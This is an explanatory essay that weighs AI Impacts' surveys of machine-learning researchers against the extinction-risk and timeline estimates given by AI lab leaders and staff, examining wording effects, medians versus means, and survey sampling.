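# Weighing surveys of machine-learning researchers against founders and lab leaders on AI risk

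## The two groups and where they disagree

Two groups supply many of the estimates of how dangerous artificial intelligence may become. One is made up of researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts, a small research project, has surveyed them four times since 2016 about when machines will match people and what may follow. The other is made up of people who found, run and staff the companies that train the most capable general systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They give their estimates individually, in interviews, essays and posts. Both sets of estimates reach people who have to act on them, such as ministers drafting rules, journalists choosing headlines and funders deciding whether safety research deserves more money. Few of these readers can check the technical arguments themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who make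 them.

In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report from Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI with current methods, says the median view among the researchers in the AI Impacts survey is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The report also includes the view of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, that talk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. Two months earlier, the same 10% had appeared in a Los Angeles Times headline, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but that figure came from Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values. After a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning, Hubinger wrote that the chance of human extinction from AI within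 the next decade was more than 10%. The first figure is the median answer in a large survey and the second is one employee's judgement, and they cover different outcomes over different spans of time, though a reader who saw both reports could easily think they confirmed the same number.

### Who belongs to each group

Published researchers are the people AI Impacts invited to its survey because they had published papers at leading machine-learning venues. Many are academics. Builders are the founders, leaders and technical staff of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Lab leaders, such as chief executives, do different work from lab staff, such as Hubinger, and answer to different people, so the two sometimes need to be considered separately.

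Some company researchers receive the survey too, because they publish at the same conferences as academics, so the disagreement is not one of academia against industry. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports that she compared respondents from industry and academia in 2023 and found a median of at least 5% for extinction or something similar in both groups. Her team thinks that few respondents are frontier-lab staff, probably because their employers publish less than they used to. Other surveys mix the groups on purpose. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute project that questions the same experts every month, includes technical staff of frontier companies alongside highly cited scientists.

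People also move between universities and companies, or work at both. LeCun was a professor at New York University during his years at Meta. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, taught at the University of Toronto and spent a decade at Google. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone "doesn't seem unreasonable", but there is no very good way to decide which group he should count in.

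The two groups differ in how their opinions become public. AI Impacts writes to every researcher on a list whose address it can find and asks them all nearly the same questions. Founders and lab leaders decide for themselves whether to speak, when, and in what words, so readers hear only from those who chose to.

### What the figures measure

The survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", or an extinction-level outcome for short. This includes a future in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost any real say over what happens. Scher's "kills us all" therefore describes a narrower outcome than the one in the survey.

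A probability for such an event is a degree of belief. A weather service can test its 10% forecasts by checking whether it rained on about a tenth of the days that received one. Nobody can test forecasts of the end of human control this way, because there are no repeated cases to count. In the FAQ, Grace writes that she sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and wants readers to treat them as rough estimates. She still thinks they are worth collecting, because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers show that this is false even if the exact numbers deserve little trust. She adds that policy rests on guesses about the future in any case, so it is better to see the guesses of relatively well-informed people than to leave everyone's unstated.

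AI Impacts publishes both a median and a mean, and the mean can be triple the median. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. If the most worried researcher moved from 60% to 90%, the mean would rise to 21.6% and the median would stay at 5%.

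In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered the general question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of a Harvard University audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject. The audience's median was in the 40–60% band and its mean was 50.5%. These two measures nearly agree, as they do when high and low answers balance, whereas the researchers' mean is about three times their median. The median describes the typical researcher, but anyone who treats every respondent's number as equally likely to be right and calculates an expected loss from them needs the mean.

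The survey's main milestone for forecasting dates is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. According to the definition reproduced in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents exclude work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as serving on a jury, and consider whether machines could do the rest, even if nobody uses them for it yet. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, rightly calls this a very high bar. The definition covers physical as well as intellectual work, and a machine that does a job better than a person but costs more does not meet it.

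AI Impacts reports an even-odds year for HLMI, the year by which the combined forecast gives it a 50% chance of arriving. Some respondents estimate how likely HLMI is by certain years, and others name the years by which it reaches certain probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, then combines the curves to get the forecast. An even-odds year of 2042 therefore means a 50% chance that HLMI arrives after 2042 or never.

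Finally, deference means moving one's belief towards someone else's because of who they are, without checking their reasons. A minister who thought the risk was 1%, reads the survey median and now works with 5% has deferred to the researchers. It would not be deference if the minister had checked an argument for the higher figure and found it sound. Everyone who crosses a bridge defers to engineers, and this is reasonable because engineers have a long record of building bridges and mostly agree about what holds one up. People who estimate the danger of advanced AI have no comparable record or agreement.

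### The latest figures side by side

AI Impacts published the newest round of the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that researchers gave an extinction-level outcome a median probability of 10%, double the median of the year before, and a mean of 18.3%. They gave even odds of HLMI by 2042.

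Among the builders, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the natural comparison because he has spoken publicly about both the risk and the timeline. At an Axios event in 2025, he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal explainer. At Davos the same year, he said he expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

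| | Published researchers | Dario Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| When they answered | December 2024 | 2025 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome | Median 10%, mean 18.3%, for an extinction-level outcome | 25%, for things going "really, really badly" |
| Date for very capable AI | Even odds of HLMI by 2042 | Better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
| Whose view it is | 1,580 respondents, not all of whom saw every question | One lab leader |

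The two columns are not very far apart on the size of the risk, though their wording differs and one man cannot represent all builders. Amodei's 25% is two and a half times the researchers' median but only about 1.4 times their mean. Portfolio reports that, across the three versions of the survey's question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least Amodei's 25%.

The dates are much further apart. At least fifteen years separate 2042 from Amodei's expectation, and the age of the survey cannot explain it, since the Davos meeting takes place in January and he was therefore speaking within weeks of the survey. A year earlier, in the 2023 round, the researchers' combined forecast had given HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. What Amodei expected was to them an outside possibility. Part of the distance is a matter of definition, because "almost all humans at almost all things" is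 an easier standard than every task at a lower price. (The researchers' own even-odds year moves to 2098 when the question concerns the automation of every occupation.)

Differing definitions probably don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Portfolio notes that the median expert on a different panel, LEAP, also expects much less progress than the leaders of the frontier labs do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey that opened in April 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Amodei had given a date three years earlier than that for AI to be superior in nearly everything.

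A better-known LEAP figure, 23%, is the panellists' average prediction of the share of LEAP's own members who would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to the world around them. Gizmodo reported it as the experts giving the tech leaders' rapid timeline "only a 23% chance", but it doesn't measure that probability and so can't be used to compare the two groups. An expert who felt sure that progress would land between two scenarios, and that the panel would then split over which to choose, could give that answer with hardly any doubt about the technology itself. The Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected the wording in its report, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum.

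The gap on dates may also have narrowed since 2024. Between 2016 and 2024, the researchers' even-odds year for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042, cutting the expected wait from 45 years to 18. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them thought artificial general intelligence already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll was small, and it defined the term as matching a well-trained person across a broad range of intellectual work, which is far less than HLMI, so it suggests only tentatively that forecasts have moved and cannot replace the 2042 figure.

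The researchers and Hubinger give similar risk figures but over different periods, so a government would plan on quite different timetables depending on which figure it accepted. The researchers gave their 10% in answer to a question with no time limit. Someone who accepts both that figure and their even odds of HLMI by 2042 will place a good part of the danger in the late 2030s and after, unless they expect disaster from systems well short of HLMI. Hubinger puts the risk at "more than 10%" within ten years.

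### Disagreement inside each group

Neither group has a single view to defer to. Of the surveyed researchers, 51% put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or more, and 49% put it lower. AI Impacts noted that individuals in its 2023 survey also disagreed a lot about dates. The researchers don't agree on a remedy either. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower.

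Smaller polls show the same spread. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and still others said nobody knows enough to give a number. Headline figures tend to leave out this last group, because a median includes only people who give an estimate.

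The builders are no more united. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement that called for making it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. LeCun, who was then at Meta, thought such fears were overblown. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", Gizmodo reports. Former staff also disagree. Coxon left Anthropic warning that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the Los Angeles Times. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

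In that report, Khlaaf is joined by Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology. Xing doubts that an AI system could get a lethal virus made, because each step of the assembly depends on sequence and temperature, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. On the chance of extinction, Xing and Khlaaf, a former lab engineer, are closer to each other than either is to Hubinger at Anthropic or to the three mathematicians in Gothenburg.

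## Settle which question is being answered

Some of the disagreement over AI risk is real, and some comes from people answering different questions. Readers commonly confuse four questions: when powerful AI will arrive, how likely an extinction-level outcome is, how much that risk worries someone compared with other harms, and what anyone should do about it. An answer to one rarely settles another. A researcher can expect HLMI in 2080, give an extinction-level outcome a 10% chance, worry mostly about deepfakes, and still want faster progress for the sake of medicine without contradicting herself.

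Many of the people AI Impacts surveyed hold mixed views of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents in the 2023 round thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A newspaper could accurately report that most AI researchers are optimistic, or that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, and many readers would think the two reports contradict each other.

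### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts asks about the arrival of human-level machines in two ways. Most respondents forecast HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A smaller group forecasts the full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to whole occupations. The two dates have been more than half a century apart in every round. They ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, or come close to it. The figures below come from Grace and colleagues for the first three rounds and from Portfolio for the last.

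| Survey round | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. They mention two differences between the questions. Only the people forecasting HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people forecasting full automation first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps picturing a surgeon at work makes people notice obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

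The gap between the two wordings is much smaller at the early end of the forecasts. In 2023 the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a difference of ten years, compared with 69 years for a 50% chance. The survey's answer therefore depends less on the wording for a government that wants to know how soon it should have a plan ready than for one that wants to know the most likely date.

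Forecasts also depend on the form in which respondents answer. Half the respondents assign probabilities to fixed years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead), and the other half assign years to fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers either way. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047, 24 years from the survey, combines the two groups' answers.

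That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a shift that many people took as news about AI. The shift is still informative because AI Impacts used both formats in both years, and even the later 2023 answer (34 years) was sooner than the previous year's combined forecast (37 years). Changes between rounds therefore deserve more trust than any single date. A writer contrasting the researchers with Amodei, who expects 2026 or 2027, can get a gap of about fifteen years or about seventy by choosing which survey question to quote.

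### The 2016 dispute over superintelligence

Knowing when human-level AI will arrive would not settle whether it will be dangerous. Researchers argued over this point in 2016, after Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, set out to test the claims of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the dangers of very advanced AI widely known. Etzioni complained that the book's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers' opinions, and he ran his own survey.

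According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent Etzioni's anonymous poll to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, which the poll defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

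Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He inferred the fellows' views on danger from their answers about timing. More than nine in ten had chosen either "never" or "more than 25 years", and he regarded 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he concluded that few of the people who should know believed in the threat.

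Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", though he had been warning about the risk for some time. Bostrom thought the dates in his own surveys were, if anything, too early. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither man considered superintelligent AI a threat. Dafoe and Russell added that the same reasoning would justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change.

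They also had a survey that did ask about harm. Bostrom had polled the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is much closer to the question in Etzioni's headline, but still not quite the same. "On balance bad" could cover mass unemployment or a more unequal world, so the figure doesn't show how many of those researchers feared an existential catastrophe.

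In his response, printed below theirs, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that all three agreed that the risk should be judged from data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not answer the objection about timing and danger, except to say that they differed on many details.

Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, but Etzioni's poll still provided some evidence about danger. The 25% of fellows who chose "never" can hardly fear a superintelligence they think nobody will build. The 67.5% who chose "more than 25 years", however, could hold any view of the risk.

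Answers to the AI Impacts survey show that researchers can expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner without becoming more alarmed about it. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. Yet the average chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put that chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

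### Four ways to ask about extinction

The survey's best-known figure also depends on wording. AI Impacts divides its respondents at random among three versions of the extinction question. The general version asks how probable it is that "future AI advances" will cause an extinction-level outcome. A version about control replaces that phrase with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third version is the general one with a limit of 100 years. In addition, nearly everyone answers a separate question about the long-run effects of HLMI. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues give these results for 2023:

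| Question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction-level outcome from failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the question about losing control of AI was double the median answer to the general question. This is illogical, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause an extinction-level outcome and can't be more probable than all of them together. No individual was necessarily inconsistent, because different people answered each version. A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

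A difference of only four percentage points in the answers doubled the median. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% in the general version and 51% in the control version. That was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, because people who estimate small probabilities tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, with few answers in between.

The same thing probably happened between the last two rounds. The median on the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions together, the share giving at least 10% rose by four or five points, to 51%. Concern grew by much less than the change in the median suggests.

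The mean stays well above the median because a probability cannot fall below zero. A researcher who thinks the danger is negligible can answer only a few points below the median, while one who thinks disaster is likely can answer fifty or more points above it. In the 2024 figures in Portfolio, across the three versions, the mean was 18.2%, 49% of researchers gave less than 10%, 25% gave between 10% and 25%, and 26% gave 25% or more. If the lowest group averaged 3% and the middle group 12%, the highest group would have to average about 53% to produce the published mean, and about a quarter of the researchers would account for three-quarters of it.

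The question about long-run effects shows how the format can lower those high answers. Its median was 5%, the same as for the general version, but its mean was only 9%, compared with 16.2%. If anything, its answers should have been higher, since respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist, and "extremely bad" is at least as broad as an extinction-level outcome. Perhaps people assign less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five.

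A different question format has changed answers far more. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. If that effect carried over to machine-learning researchers, the 5% median would mean very little. Grace gives three reasons to doubt that it does. Someone who believes the risk is tiny but feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have had more time to come across other rare events, give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. She also knows of only one study that found the effect. These are good reasons not to discard the median,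 but nobody seems to have tested this directly by asking the researchers themselves the "1 in X" question.

It is also unclear what respondents have in mind when they answer. Grace concedes that the survey cannot separate literal extinction from severe disempowerment. Some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance, which is some evidence that extinction makes up a small part of the total.

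### Naming a single worry

People cite a much lower figure, about 3%, as evidence that researchers do not take extinction seriously. It comes from a survey by a team at University College London, first published in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The team collected the names of people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. In the summer of 2024, it emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and did not pay anyone for replying.

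Recipients started 7,595 of the UCL team's surveys and completed 5,318. The team's stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. The team analysed 4,260 surveys, equal to about 4% of the people invited, after excluding people who had not finished or had not ticked "yes" on a consent form. A fifth of the completed surveys were therefore left out. AI Impacts compares that 4% with its own 15%, but its 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so the fairer comparison is with 7.6%, which is still markedly lower.

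The 3% comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

Even the most common worry reached only 10.6% on this question, so the 3.4% for existential risk should be compared with that figure. The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew the categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although the AI Impacts question treats permanent disempowerment as equivalent to extinction, and a failure of control is the usual explanation of how either would happen. Adding these three to existential risk gives at most 10%, since some answers will have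 fallen under two headings. That is still a small minority, but it is about as large as the group who named malicious use.

The UCL team's own results show how much asking for a single main worry lowers every figure. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% of the same researchers ticked misinformation and fake news on a list of possible harms, but only 8.8% named misinformation as their main worry. The 3.4% is no better evidence that AI researchers are relaxed about extinction than the 8.8% is that they are relaxed about fake news. Karanam, one of the team, comes close to concluding that they are relaxed about extinction in the title of an article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

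The results are quite different when AI Impacts asks researchers to rate each worry separately. In the 2024 round, 46% and 43% of respondents said that two scenarios about powerful AI systems with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to Portfolio, while 83% said so of the spread of false information. Misinformation therefore ranks above runaway AI in both surveys, as the UCL team say. They are also right that extinction is more prominent in the public argument than among researchers' own concerns.

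None of this conflicts with a median of 10%. Suppose a hundred researchers all think an extinction-level outcome has a 10% chance of happening at some point, and also see AI-made fakes in their news every morning. If asked for one worry, 97 of them could sensibly name something that is already happening, while all hundred would still put the chance of extinction at 10%. People choose a main worry based on how likely it is, how soon it will come, how bad it would be and whether they feel able to do anything about it, and the UCL figure can't show how much each of these counted.

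*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a similar mismatch between worry and severity. The experts rated the severity of the AI risks in their own fields, then each picked three of 24 risks as their greatest concerns for the next five years. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th among the concerns and 20th by severity.

O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking researchers for probabilities, as the AI Impacts survey does, treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. They have a point, and the framing effects above support it. But they propose asking a different question, and a minister who needs to know whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 0.1% or 10% can't learn that from a list of worries, however well compiled.

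### Preferring a slower pace

Researchers' policy preferences are even harder to infer from their other answers. AI Impacts asks which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change of speed affects all projects equally. In 2023, 35% preferred a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. In the 2024 round, 34% preferred slower progress and 34% faster, and the share who wanted "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9%. In the round in which half the researchers gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, only about a third preferred a slower pace.

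The assumption that everyone slows equally removes the most common objection to slowing down, which is that a competitor would carry on. A respondent could therefore prefer a slower world on those terms and still oppose any law that one country might pass. There was much wider agreement on a less drastic remedy. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

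*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may well have moved since December 2024, but the difference between this figure and AI Impacts' 34% doesn't measure how far. The newer figure concerns frontier development and includes people who would stop it, whereas AI Impacts asked about the pace of AI progress as a whole and did not offer stopping as an answer.

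The statement that many lab leaders signed in 2023 belongs here too, although people often cite it as evidence of how likely the signers think extinction is. The text reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but gives no probability. Someone could honestly sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

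### The same test for lab leaders

AI Impacts publishes its survey questions, so readers can check what respondents were asked. Founders and lab leaders mostly choose their own terms, often in conversation, and seldom define them. When Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", he may have meant extinction, a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power, or a disaster that kills millions but from which the world recovers. The survey's extinction-level outcome clearly includes extinction, probably includes a permanent dictatorship, and excludes a disaster from which the world recovers. If he meant all three, his answer to the survey's question would be below 25% and might match the researchers' mean.

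"AGI", for artificial general intelligence, is an even looser term. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, suggested that its new model Astra might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. He can hardly have meant HLMI, which also covers physical work. Surveys of researchers have the same problem when they don't define the term. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, but they deliberately left it undefined and warn that respondents will have understood it in different ways.

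Surveys use "catastrophe" for harms that differ in size by a factor of hundreds. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years, unless developers introduce more safeguards. The figure appears to come from the study that ranked overreliance 20th. It sounds like the AI Impacts median, but the experts' threshold was more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A severe enough hurricane can cause financial losses that large without threatening civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute survey described by Insider.gr set its threshold at the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, summarised by Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe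 this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That 36% is the share of respondents who found such a catastrophe plausible, and it would be a serious mistake to quote it as the probability that one happens.

Lab staff often specify the outcome more precisely than their employers do, but their estimates have different time limits and conditions. A note in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two more estimates alongside Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

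Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown, so his overall estimate could be lower. Suppose he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10%. His overall estimate would be 40%, halfway between 70% and 10%. He may think regulation or a slowdown is much less likely, which would put his overall estimate close to 70%, but a reader can't work it out from the conditional figure alone.

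Two claims that differ only in breadth or time limit are still partly comparable. Extinction within ten years is one way an extinction-level outcome could happen at some point. If Hubinger is consistent, his answer to the survey's general question must therefore be at least as high as his ten-year figure, which puts him above the median researcher. The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because a researcher who answers 10% to the general question might put extinction within the decade at 9% or at practically nothing.

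Some statements give no precise probability or time frame. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The outcome is fairly clear, and it resembles the disempowerment half of the survey's question. But one reader will take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 30%, and "very near" could mean one year or five. It is better to ask him for a number than to supply one on his behalf.

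### A checklist for matching two claims

Before treating two claims about AI risk as agreeing or disagreeing, a reader can put these questions to both:

1. Is the claim about a date, a probability, a ranking of worries or a policy? If the two claims differ here, neither can refute the other.
2. What exactly has to happen for the claim to come true? If one outcome includes the other, the broader one must have at least as high a probability.
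3. By when? A figure for the next ten years sets a minimum for the same person's figure with no time limit.
4. Does it depend on a condition, such as HLMI existing or governments doing nothing?
5. Is the number one person's probability, a median, a mean or a share of people? The Forecasting Research Institute's 23%, a prediction of how panellists would vote, is none of these.
6. Could a change of wording account for the difference? For HLMI dates, a gap of 17 years is no larger than the one AI Impacts produced by changing the format of the answer.

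## Check who was asked and who replied

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading result if it goes to the wrong people, or if only those with strong feelings reply. A survey's sampling frame is the list of people invited to take it. If a group that matters to the question is missing or scarce on that list, the survey has a coverage gap. Non-response bias occurs when people who answer hold different views from people who ignored the invitation. Either problem could have distorted AI Impacts' finding that 51% of researchers put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or more, and simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of how much.

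### How AI Impacts recruits researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed groups of AI experts they could reach: people who had attended certain conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. People who travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence already take the subject seriously, so that part of the sample can't represent AI researchers as a whole. This objection doesn't apply to the 100 most cited authors, but a group of that size can produce only a small number of replies.

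AI Impacts instead selects people by their publications. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 procedure in detail, and AI Impacts says the other rounds were very similar. The team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the most prestigious. AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics. One paper is enough to get on the list, so a doctoral student with a single joint paper counts as much as a famous professor.

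The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses.

In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed only NeurIPS and ICML authors, and it contacted only half of them because it shared the addresses with another survey. The longer list of venues in 2023 could have changed the results by bringing in people with different opinions, but it seems to have made little difference. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who hadn't gave dates for a 50% chance of HLMI that were only about three months apart. Their dates for full automation differed by six years, a small gap given that the whole sample put it 93 years away.

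Before the main mailing, the team tested whether offering money would raise the response rate. It offered $50 to one group, a twentieth of the list, and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. It announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders after the invitation, before closing the survey on 24 October 2023. The survey took a median of 16 minutes.

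Payment is the most useful of these measures against bias, because it attracts people who don't care about the subject. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is silly may still spend fifteen minutes on the survey for $50. The invitation also helps, because it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so recipients couldn't easily accept or refuse because of their views on risk. However, the email named the researchers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out that the survey covered risk.

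Finally, the survey software assigns most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which keeps the survey short and still gives a random sample for each question. In 2023, 2,637 of the 2,778 respondents (95%) answered one of three versions of the extinction question. Only 655 answered the version with a 100-year limit, because almost all the others received a different version. Some readers have mistaken the smaller number for a low response rate.

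### What changed in the 2024 round

Portfolio gives the figures for the newest round, which appear here beside those that Grace and colleagues give for 2023.

| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which invitees had published | 2022 | 2023 |
| Email addresses invited | 20,066 | 19,874 |
| Replies | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Replies per 100 addresses invited | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Respondents in the published results | 2,778 | 1,580 |
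| Answers to the extinction-level questions | 2,637 | 1,489 |

The response rates are usually quoted as 15% for 2023 and 10% for 2024, which exaggerates the fall because only the 2023 figure leaves out addresses that didn't work. Including those addresses in both years, the rate fell from 13.8% to 10.3%, a drop of a quarter rather than a third.

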